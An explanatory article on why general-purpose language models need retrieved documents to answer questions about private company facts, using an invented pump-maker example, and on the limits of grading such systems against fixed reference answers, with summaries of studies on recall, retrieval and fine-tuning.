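# Why general-purpose language models need retrieved context for domain-specific questions, and why reference answers are a limited test of the results

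## Language models, retrieved context and reference answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable are general-purpose models, trained on text about nearly everything. Companies also want answers about their own contracts, manuals and rules, most of which never appeared in any training text. The usual remedy is to search the company's documents first and add the results to the model's input along with the question. Evaluators then usually check the model's answers against reference answers that a person or another model wrote beforehand.

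### How training puts knowledge into a model

Training starts with collecting text. Developers gather trillions of tokens from web crawls, books and reference works, strip out menus and boilerplate, and remove duplicates, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe. Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that did follow and computes a penalty, the loss:

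loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that turn an input into probabilities. Models have from millions to more than a trillion of them. Anything a trained model retains from its training text is stored in these numbers, not in a list of facts or a library of documents that it could look up.

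A language model's weights come to encode facts because facts help it predict the next token. A model cannot reliably continue "The capital of Peru is" unless its weights encode the answer in some form. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token followed the same words in the training text, a quantity that *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines formally. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the uneven frequency of facts in training text as a primary source of hallucination, the fluent statement of things that are false. By the same logic, if an abbreviation has a common meaning and a private one, a model will tend to use the common one.

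A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book test is one in which the model answers without any documents. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on sample instructions and on people's preferences between answers, so that it answers a question instead of extending the text. The weights then stay the same for every later question, so the model can use new information in its input but does not retain it once that input is gone.

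The information in a model's weights depends on the data its developer collected. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, among them public web pages, material from partners and text written by other AI models. OpenAI's web crawler is not designed to get around paywalls or enter password-protected sites. The training data may therefore well include another company's published data sheets, but almost certainly not its intranet. OpenAI may also train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings, so the data could include an internal rule that an employee pasted into a chat, but this is not a reliable way for a model to learn such rules.

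Training data also ends at some date. OpenAI's specification sheet, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, although the training summary mentions some data from as late as 6 August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026, and explains the date as the point up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. These dates are approximate. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) probed models with successive versions of the same sources and found that the effective cutoff often differs drastically from the reported one and varies from source to source. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 from the developer and April 2024 from the model itself, while the benchmark's own measurements show breaks at February 2023 and December 2024. The cutoff hardly matters for a company's internal documents, because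 a rule that never left the company's server is missing from the weights whether it dates from 2015 or last week.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a German pump maker uses "WP" to mean *Werksprüfung*, a works inspection. Elsewhere in Germany, it usually means *Wärmepumpe*, a heat pump. An employee asks the company's chatbot, "Wie lange gilt eine WP-Freigabe?" (How long is a WP approval valid?) Under the company's rules, approvals are valid for 18 months, or 12 months for series T7. The company's reference answer for testing the chatbot is "18 Monate" (18 months).

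Without documents, a general-purpose model may take the question to be about heat pumps. Even if it interprets "WP" as a works inspection, perhaps because someone mentioned the employer's trade, the number 18 is not in its weights. It can respond with a request for clarification, a refusal or an invented answer. Real companies use many such terms. The test collection in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which imitates a technology company's files, deliberately includes codenames, acronyms and jargon that are essential for finding the right document and "meaningless outside the company".

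### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

One could paste the company's documents into the model's input. That works for a handful of files. It does not work for the collection that Sun and colleagues built, which holds about 512,000 documents and 601 million tokens, roughly 650 times the longest input GPT-6 Astra accepts. A system has to choose what to supply. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, does this by searching the collection and handing the model only the passages that look relevant. (Fine-tuning, further training that writes chosen data into the weights, is the main alternative.)

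*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, May 2020) introduced the method under that name. Two slightly earlier systems, REALM and ORQA, had already joined a search system to a language model, for questions whose answer is a phrase copied from a document. Lewis and colleagues extended the idea to models that write their answers freely. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides the standard procedure into an indexing phase, which happens before anyone asks a question, and a generation phase, which runs for each question.

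Indexing begins with splitting the documents into passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Such fixed windows are quick to produce, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that they can split a thought. If a cut in the pump maker's documents falls between "18 months" and the exception for series T7, a search may return the general rule without its exception. Some newer methods therefore have a language model propose the boundaries, which requires an extra pass over the whole collection.

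The system then builds an index, commonly a keyword index or an embedding index. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. An embedding index stores each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sun and colleagues used an embedding model that produces 3,072 numbers per passage.

At question time the two kinds of index lead to different searches. The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It finds "WP" wherever "WP" occurs. If the rule only ever spells out *Werksprüfung*, BM25 has little to go on. Embedding search turns the question into a list of numbers too and looks for the passages whose lists lie closest. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, the probability of choosing passage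 *z* for question *x* grows with the exponential of the inner product of their two embeddings, that is, the sum obtained by multiplying the lists number by number:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here d(z) is the passage's embedding and q(x) is the question's. This search can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the question. It also reflects the associations its embedding model learned in training, which for "WP" probably relate to heat pumps.

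Whether keyword or embedding search works better seems to depend on the documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, the best system of Lewis and colleagues exactly matched a reference answer on 44.0% of the development questions with its trained embedding search, and on 31.8% when they substituted BM25, a keyword search. In Sun and colleagues' tests on synthetic company files, 68.8% of answers were correct with BM25 and 51.4% with embeddings. BM25 did better even on the questions they had phrased to avoid the documents' own wording, by 44.8% to 32.8%. They suggest, as one likely reason, that embedding models are trained on public text, which contains few internal acronyms. Because the files are synthetic, the gap may be a different size at a real company.

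In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the same collection affects results. They kept the 500 questions and the relevant documents fixed and added other documents, increasing the total from 1,144 to 511,959. On a combined score for correct and complete answers, BM25 fell from 74.7 to 50.5, and embedding search with a small embedding model fell from 58.1 to 29.9. Many systems now run both searches and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues call a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases.

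The system next puts the best passages, often five or ten, in the model's input with the question and usually an instruction. Another model may reorder the passages first. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave its models five passages per question and told them to answer only from those passages, in the language of the question, which was German for part of the data.

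Answering is then ordinary text generation. The model assigns probabilities to the next token as before, except that the passages now belong to the preceding text, and "18 Monate" becomes a likely continuation because it stands a few lines further up. Lewis and colleagues made the dependence explicit. One of their two variants computes an answer's probability from each retrieved passage separately and adds the results, weighted by how well the passage matched the question:

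p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Most current systems put all the passages into a single input instead of computing the sum. In a growing number of systems, which researchers call agentic, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Agents use more tokens. The one that Wang and colleagues tested, which opened and searched raw files, scored 77.4 on the smallest collection, slightly above BM25, but used 39 times as many tokens per question. On the full collection, its score dropped to 30.7.

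An experiment by Lewis and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that a model's answers depend on the supplied text. They listed 82 world leader positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked a model with fixed weights who held each post, using an index of Wikipedia from either 2016 or 2018. When the index matched the year, the model named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the other year's index, it was right 12% of the time for 2016 and 4% for 2018.

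### Reference answers and test sets

To evaluate such a system, developers assemble a test set of questions, each with a reference answer (also called a gold answer) that is treated as correct. The system answers every question without access to the references. A grader, which may be a string comparison, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, compares each answer with its reference, and the developers report the average score.

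Scoring against reference answers grew up around questions with short, fixed answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented *SQuAD* as a test of reading comprehension. It contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a segment of the accompanying passage, so a correct answer has few possible forms. Even so, one reference answer was not enough, and the development and test sets have around three per question. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016), an early paper on the task, calculated its word-overlap score using whichever reference matched best.

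Questions about company documents rarely have such simple answers, so their test sets are more elaborate. Each of the 500 questions in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* comes with a reference answer and a list of facts a complete answer should contain, and most come with the documents that contain those facts. A language model judges whether an answer agrees with the reference and checks the facts one by one. An answer that conflicts with the reference scores zero; otherwise its score is the share of the listed facts it contains. Sun and colleagues treat the references as "revisable hypotheses" and collect corrections for later releases, because among half a million documents, one that nobody looked at may answer a question better than the document they generated the question from.

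A model can also score well on a test set by recalling answers from its training instead of using the retrieved passages. In the 2020 experiments, the model correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so those answers must have come from its weights. The most common RAG test sets still draw on Wikipedia, which every current model has in its training text, and Tang and colleagues conclude that part of every score on them is recall. They recommend testing the same questions closed-book, with retrieved passages, and with the correct passages placed in the input by hand. The pump maker's question hardly has this problem, because no outside model could recall the answer.

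The stored reference answer, "18 Monate" (18 months), is correct but incomplete, because the period for series T7 is 12 months. An answer that includes this exception is more informative than the reference, and "anderthalb Jahre" (a year and a half) means the same as the reference, but some graders would mark such correct answers as errors. If the employee adds that the pump is a T7, the reference itself is wrong.

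The first claim in this small case is that a general-purpose model needs supplied context to answer the question if its training text lacked the company's rule. This would be false if such models could answer dependably without documents, either from their original weights or after fine-tuning. The second claim is that a fixed reference cannot verify every correct answer. This would be false if careful authors could foresee every question and every acceptable wording, or if a good enough grader could make up for gaps in their references.

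## What a model knows without being given documents

Whether the pump maker's chatbot needs the company's documents depends first on what its model learned in training. Researchers test this with closed-book questions, nearly always about public facts, because they can't estimate how often the training text mentioned other facts. The company's 18-month rule fits on the same scale of frequency, with zero mentions.

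### How facts enter the weights

One training document changes the weights only a little. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, give the relation for a fact *f* that makes up a share p(f) of the training text:

expected update from f ∝ p(f)

A model learns a fact more reliably when thousands of pages repeat it, because each repetition moves the weights in much the same direction. If a fact appears on only three pages, updates from unrelated text can undo the effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers mixed invented facts into pretraining and tracked the probabilities the model gave them. Knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates and faded unless the fact came up again. Varied wording also helps. In another experiment the paper describes, a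 fine-tuned model could recall facts only if pretraining had presented them in several sentence patterns.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of training documents about it, starting from zero. They made up 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, wrote varied documents about each, and mixed a controlled number of them into the training text of small models. On multiple-choice questions about facts with no documents, the models did about as well as random guessing. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 10 to 100 documents helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

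Training documents in another language added little. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, a document in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question, and with 7 billion parameters it was worth 5.9% as much. Gaber and colleagues attribute much of this to the two languages having separate tokens, because facts did not transfer even between two copies of English when each copy had its own tokens. German shares an alphabet and many word pieces with English, so transfer between those two is probably better.

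*LMEnt* (2025) tracked how models learn and forget facts during pretraining and found that a fact's frequency alone does not explain the pattern. When the fact first appears in training and the forms of the names in it may also matter.

### Document counts and popularity

Two studies of models from the GPT-3 period connected these mechanics to question answering. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They did this for 2.1 terabytes of text and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on it. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer,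 and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts are rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 matched documents contained enough information to answer the question.

People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents in the first run, but barely changed on those that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. Some of the drop may be because the second run was about 30% shorter, but the pattern across questions fits a causal effect of the documents on accuracy.

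Accuracy on rare questions rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people. Their introduction puts the figure at a quadrillion parameters, and their detailed analysis at more than a quintillion. Collecting more text looked no more promising, because the same facts were rare in all five collections they compared. Giving the model the right Wikipedia paragraph along with the question worked much better, especially for rare facts.

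Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, estimated how much the web discusses a subject from the monthly views of its Wikipedia page instead of from document counts. They generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. On the 4,000 questions whose subjects had the fewest views, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on these questions when it was given one retrieved paragraph. Scale helped mainly with popular subjects, but on those subjects retrieval sometimes made large models worse, because the paragraph misled them.

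### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Both studies took wrong answers about rare facts to mean that the models had not memorised them. A wrong answer can also come from a fact that is in the weights but that the question does not bring out, and an accuracy score cannot distinguish the two. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile to separate them. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. A question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that the grader could clearly mark:

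g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. It *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without that text. Two of these follow the order in which the article states the fact, and two reverse it. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money lists the founders, and the text supplied in the encoding task stops just before the bassist's name. The questions in the original order ask who the bassist was, and the reversed ones ask which band Bobby Paterson helped to found. The last four questions for each fact are multiple-choice versions.

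The results below are percentages of the facts the graders could score. "Thinking" means the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
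| Gemma3, 1 billion parameters | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) offers two reasons why thinking helps even with simple facts. The extra tokens let the model do more computation regardless of their content, and related facts in the intermediate text make the right answer more likely.

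Gemini-3-Pro's gap between popular and rare facts was larger in recall than in encoding. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reversing the question also reduced recall, even though models could usually choose the right answer to a reversed question from four options.

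The strongest models now get rare public facts wrong mostly because they fail to recall them, even though they have encoded them. The older explanation, that the model never encoded the fact, still fits small models. The smallest Gemma, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose from 13% to 32% between the two. The estimate of a quintillion parameters looks too pessimistic because it rests on counting every wrong answer as a missing fact and predates models that think before answering.

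WikiProfile covers only Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text, so its 95–98% figure would be a poor guess for a trade journal. Its test of whether a model knows a fact is also strict, because a model that always answers the forward question correctly still fails if it cannot answer the reversed one. A company's employees may only ever ask the forward question.

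### Common, rare and private facts

Facts fall into three groups that need different remedies. A common public fact, such as the capital of Peru, appears in thousands of training documents, and current models recall it directly. A rare public fact, such as the name of Love and Money's bassist, appears in a few. A strong model has probably encoded it but may need thinking, or a hint in the question, to recall it. A private fact, such as the pump maker's 18 months, appears in no training documents.

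Thinking, better prompts and other recall methods can help a model recall public facts that its weights contain, but they cannot do this for a private fact. In the relation that Badhe and colleagues give, p(f) is zero for such a fact and training makes no update for it. Accuracy on the facts that Gaber and colleagues invented likewise stayed at chance when no document had mentioned those facts. A larger model trained on the same public text would have the same gap. Unless the model is trained on the company's own text, someone has to supply the rule with the question.

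A fact is private here if no training text states it, whatever its subject. If the pump maker prints the 18-month rule in a data sheet on its website, the rule becomes a rare public fact, and later models may encode it. If the company then changes the period to 24 months, models trained before the change may give the old figure, and the new one is as unavailable to them as a private fact.

A user cannot easily tell a recall failure from a missing fact, because both can produce a fluent wrong answer. Having the model think longer does not settle which one occurred. In WikiProfile, thinking produced correct answers for fewer than 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Those were Wikipedia facts, with plenty of related public text to reason from, and some may have been in the weights after all. Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on answers produced this way may encourage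 hallucination.

### The same facts with invented names

A direct way to measure how much a model relies on memory is to keep a set of facts and change the names. In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and had language models write roughly 6,300 encyclopaedia-style pages from them, in two versions. One version uses the real names, and the other replaces them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Gu and colleagues also shifted all the dates by a constant and removed any page whose real subject a model could still guess when told the names were false.

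They then wrote 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several pages, again in both versions. The difference between the two scores is what they call the knowledge advantage:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is performance with real names and P_S with synthetic ones. Since the sentences and the reasoning are the same, the difference reflects what the model gains from the real names appearing in its training data. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

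| What the model had | Real names (P_R) | Invented names (P_S) | KA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Results of repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| The right pages among ten | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

Without documents, the model could answer almost nothing about the invented world, but with the right pages it did slightly better there than in the real one. Since the questions were the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the model had failed for lack of the text. Retrieval alone did not close the gap. A single search found 56.1% of the needed pages among its top five results with real names and 45.0% with invented ones. The search system used a language model to index the pages, so unfamiliar names probably hurt its performance too.

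Later evidence is less reassuring about how well models read unfamiliar text. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of every introduction by replacing names, numbers and dates. All nine models always had the document, but they scored significantly lower on the fictitious versions when a question called for reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. They rarely gave the real-world answer from memory, so they were not simply ignoring the document.

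Two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, appear in both studies with opposite results. The smaller one lost 7.0 points on the reasoning questions in MemoReason, but scored 10.3 points higher with invented names in SynthWorlds when it had the right pages. This may be because SynthWorlds questions can be answered with a single name or date, while many in MemoReason require arithmetic or broader inference. Gu and colleagues suggest that memorised facts can also distract a model from a page about the real world. Both effects are small compared with GPT-5-mini's rise from 0.2 to 90.1 when it was given the right pages. Still, a company's documents are full of names that aren't in any model's training data, so some loss is possible even when the search works.

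### Why public tests can hide this dependence

Tang and colleagues pointed out that recall accounts for part of any score on a Wikipedia-based test, which makes such a score a P_R. MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions that combine several facts, was designed so that models could not answer without the reference text. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-3.3-70B, a later open model, nevertheless reaches an F1 of over 26 on it without any documents. Models also use recall when a page is available. In a second task, which asked models to reach a target page by following links, GPT-5-mini could read the full pages, yet in 35% of steps its written reasoning mentioned something that was not on any page it had visited.

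A company that chose a system for its score of 49.8 on the real-name questions could get worse results than it expected, because the same system scored 24.4 when its model could not recognise the names. Neither score predicts how well the system would work on real company files, which differ from invented encyclopaedia pages.

Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its score with documents corrects for remembered answers only some of the time. For GPT-5-mini with one search, subtraction gives 49.8 − 21.6 = 28.2, near the 24.4 the model scored with invented names. With the right pages supplied, it gives 66.5, far below the model's invented-name score of 90.1, because it also removes many remembered answers that the model could have read in those pages. A closed-book run shows that a model can answer some of a test's questions from memory. Questions whose answers no public page contains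 are a better test of how much a system depends on its documents.

### What a model can do without the document

A model without the company's documents still has general knowledge that isn't tied to particular names. Gu and colleagues separate facts about named things from knowledge such as arithmetic or what a university is, and their renaming removes only the first. A general-purpose model can therefore explain what a works inspection is for, list what an inspector usually checks, suggest that the approval period is probably in the quality manual, and ask which pump series the employee means.

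Language models tend to be less reliable as questions become more specific. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on standardised bar exam questions but frequently invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. In one medical study they cite, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the relevant symptoms. Facts in the prompt help less when the knowledge needed to interpret them is rare.

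A model can also guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models answered some kinds of question, such as which country something is in, with high accuracy even for obscure subjects, probably because names give clues. When a question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red for a colour. A model could guess approval periods in the same way, since published rules tend to use round figures like 12 or 24 months. A model that always guessed 12 months would be right about series T7 but wrong about most of the company's pumps. If the only test question were about T7, it would get full marks without having seen the rule.

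## Training a company's facts into the model

A company can change what a model's weights contain by training it further. The pump maker could train a model whose weights it can access on its manuals, then let employees ask questions without any search. If this worked dependably, a model would need supplied context only if it hadn't been trained on the company's text.

### Three ways to train on documents

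The simplest method is to continue pretraining an existing model on the raw text of the company's documents, with the same next-token loss as in the original pretraining. This trains the model to continue the documents, which is a different task from answering questions about them.

Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with answers. For each pair, the training lowers

loss = −Σ log p(answer token | question, preceding answer tokens)

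so the weights shift towards producing that answer when that question appears. Someone has to write the pairs. For the pump maker, that means one about how long a WP approval lasts, one about the exception for series T7, and more for every other rule.

In synthetic continued pretraining, a language model rewrites a company's documents many times, for example as explanations, dialogues or case studies. The company then trains its own model on the rewrites.

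All three methods can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. This needs much less computing power than training all the weights and is easy to undo.

### What ContinuousBench measured

In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns from raw text about things it has never encountered. They built the benchmark to test privacy-protected training data, which required facts that no model already knew. Each release pairs a new text collection with questions about it, and they plan a new release every quarter so that later models cannot have trained on the answers.

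The benchmark has two collections, GEMINON and NEWS. GEMINON describes invented creatures in the style of Pokémon, such as Boreling, an ice-type creature. A program generates the creatures' attributes, and articles in several formats repeat them, so that each fact in the main test appears in about 200 records. A separate set of questions covers facts that appear in only one record. NEWS consists of press articles published after the models' training data ended. Its main test includes a question only if at least 200 articles support the answer. One question is who was the match referee at a September 2025 cricket match that 648 articles covered.

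Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 200,000 records from each collection. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 records, or about 1.6 passes through the data. The models then answered questions without documents. GEMINON answers had to match the reference exactly, while a language model judged the NEWS answers because correct ones can differ in wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

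| Questions | 1B, before | 1B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINON, facts in about 200 records | 1.0 | 88.2 | 1.1 | 96.4 |
| GEMINON, facts in one record | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| NEWS, facts in at least 200 articles | 9.6 | 51.3 | 14.1 | 70.4 |

Training can put new facts into the weights of even a small model. Within the same collection, training taught the model facts that appeared hundreds of times but almost never facts that appeared once. The gains on NEWS were smaller, probably because real articles contain extraction errors, contradict each other and cover events unevenly. Accuracy on NEWS also rose with the number of supporting articles.

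A company's rules are usually closer to the one-record case. The pump maker's quality manual states the 18-month period once, and perhaps a training slide and a few emails repeat it. Duplicating the manual 200 times would not recreate the GEMINON condition, because the GEMINON records differ from one another.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether synthetic text can replace the original documents as training data. They trained a generator on each collection, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the generator's output. Without privacy protection, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.5% on GEMINON and 65.5% on NEWS, not far below its scores after training on the originals.

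They then trained the generator with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result. A smaller value of its parameter ε means stronger protection. GEMINON accuracy fell to 13.7% at ε = 100 and to 3.9% at ε = 10. The text's similarity to the original collection, by a standard measure, was 0.73 at ε = 10 and 0.83 without protection, so the text had kept the style but lost most of the facts. With present methods, a company that wants this guarantee for personal data in its files would lose most of what the training was supposed to teach.

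### Why raw text teaches little, and what rewriting adds

In the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the raw text of a collection closer in size to a department's files. The collection had 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and Yang tuned the number of passes over it. When the models answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions without the documents, the trained model did worse than the original.

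Yang suggests two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general command of English, and a single wording of each fact gives the model little to generalise from. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. Public knowledge avoids this problem because textbooks, forum threads and lecture notes explain the same facts in different words.

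Yang's method, EntiGraph, is meant to create that variety artificially. A language model, in this case GPT-4, lists the important people, things and concepts in a document, then writes passages about how different pairs or trios of them relate according to the document. This turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training the model on the synthetic text, mixed with some general web text to limit forgetting, raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, and it grew much more slowly with plain paraphrases.

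A simplified mathematical model in the dissertation shows how rewriting can help without adding information. It treats knowledge as a set of known links between pairs of concepts. The source documents state each possible link with probability *p*. Each round of rewriting picks a random pair and, if a chain of stated links connects the two, writes out the links that follow from the chain. After *t* rounds, the expected share of known links is approximately

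share(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here C reflects how many pairs a chain can connect, a_k is the chance that the model learns a link of type *k* in one round, and μ(k) is the share of links of that type. The curve rises quickly, slows to logarithmic growth and then levels off. If the pump maker's manual expands "WP" in its glossary and gives the 18-month period in a later chapter, a rewrite can put both in one sentence.

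Later work needed less elaborate prompts. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts that ask for things like key concepts, a case study, or an explanation in a teacher's style. Qwen2.5-7B wrote texts from 200 SQuAD passages, and a copy of the model was trained on them. With 3,200 texts per passage, together about 4,000 times the size of the original, accuracy without the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, close to the 91.4% that the untrained model scored with the passages. SQuAD passages come from Wikipedia, though, so part of the gain may come from facts that the model had already encoded but could not recall. On Yang's collection, which has longer texts and harder questions, the same method reached only 57.0%.

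Whether training on rewrites is practical depends on the amount of text. The 200 SQuAD passages total about 30,000 tokens, few enough to give a current model with every question, without any search. At the same ratio of rewrites to source text, about 4,000 to 1, the 601 million tokens in the synthetic company files that Sun and colleagues built would require 2.4 trillion tokens of rewrites. Even EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to 1 would require 210 billion.

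Rewriting also introduces errors. Yang's team checked 150 sentences from the EntiGraph text by hand. About half were subjective statements, and the articles supported 94.4% of the rest. An error rate of one in eighteen may be tolerable for essays and stories, but in a manual it could mean that the model learns a wrong inspection period.

### Training and retrieval side by side

Several studies have compared models trained on documents with models that search them. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more than 10,000 four-option questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia text about events in 2024. It compared three 7-billion-parameter models whose training data ended before those events. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used scientific questions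 about catalytic materials and immunology adjuvants (substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect), and GPT-4o scored the free-form answers out of 10.

Girotti (2026), *Secure Domain Adaptation of Mistral-7B for Banking*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, is the only comparison here that uses an organisation's private data. Girotti wrote roughly 1,600 question-and-answer pairs for a department of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, trained an open model on them with LoRA, and built a search index from 3,500 pages of internal documents. The bank normally forbids staff to send such data to outside AI services, so everything ran on its own machines. People gave the answers to 100 new questions scores out of 10.

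| Test and model | No training, no documents | No training, with documents | Trained, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events of 2024, Llama2-7B (%) | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 on raw text; 83.2 on questions and answers |
| 265 articles and books, Llama 3 8B (%) | 39.5 | 60.4 | 56.2 on rewrites |
| 200 SQuAD passages, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | 31.3 | 91.4 (right passage supplied) | 91.3 on rewrites |
| Catalytic materials, Qwen3-8B (out of 10) | 6.08 | 6.75 | 7.92 on questions and answers |
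| Immunology adjuvants, Qwen3-8B (out of 10) | 5.61 | 6.04 | 6.72 on questions and answers |
| ABN AMRO, Mistral-7B (out of 10) | not tested | 6.1 | 5.8 on questions and answers |

In the 2024 test, where random guessing would score 25%, training on raw text did far worse than retrieval. Training on questions and answers scored highest, but that result overstates how well it works. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages, so many of the training questions probably covered facts that were also in the test. The trained model also learned to pick one of four options during training, while the retrieval system's model had only three worked examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning the format of the task.

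The scientific results have a similar weakness. The models were trained on questions and answers from the same benchmarks that supplied the test, so they could also have learned what a good answer looks like. The corpora consist of published papers, and Li and colleagues were promoting their own method. Still, they found a weakness in retrieval. For a question about the adjuvant AbISCO-300, the search returned passages about AbISCO-100, and the model could not answer. A search could easily confuse a company's part numbers and product codes in the same way.

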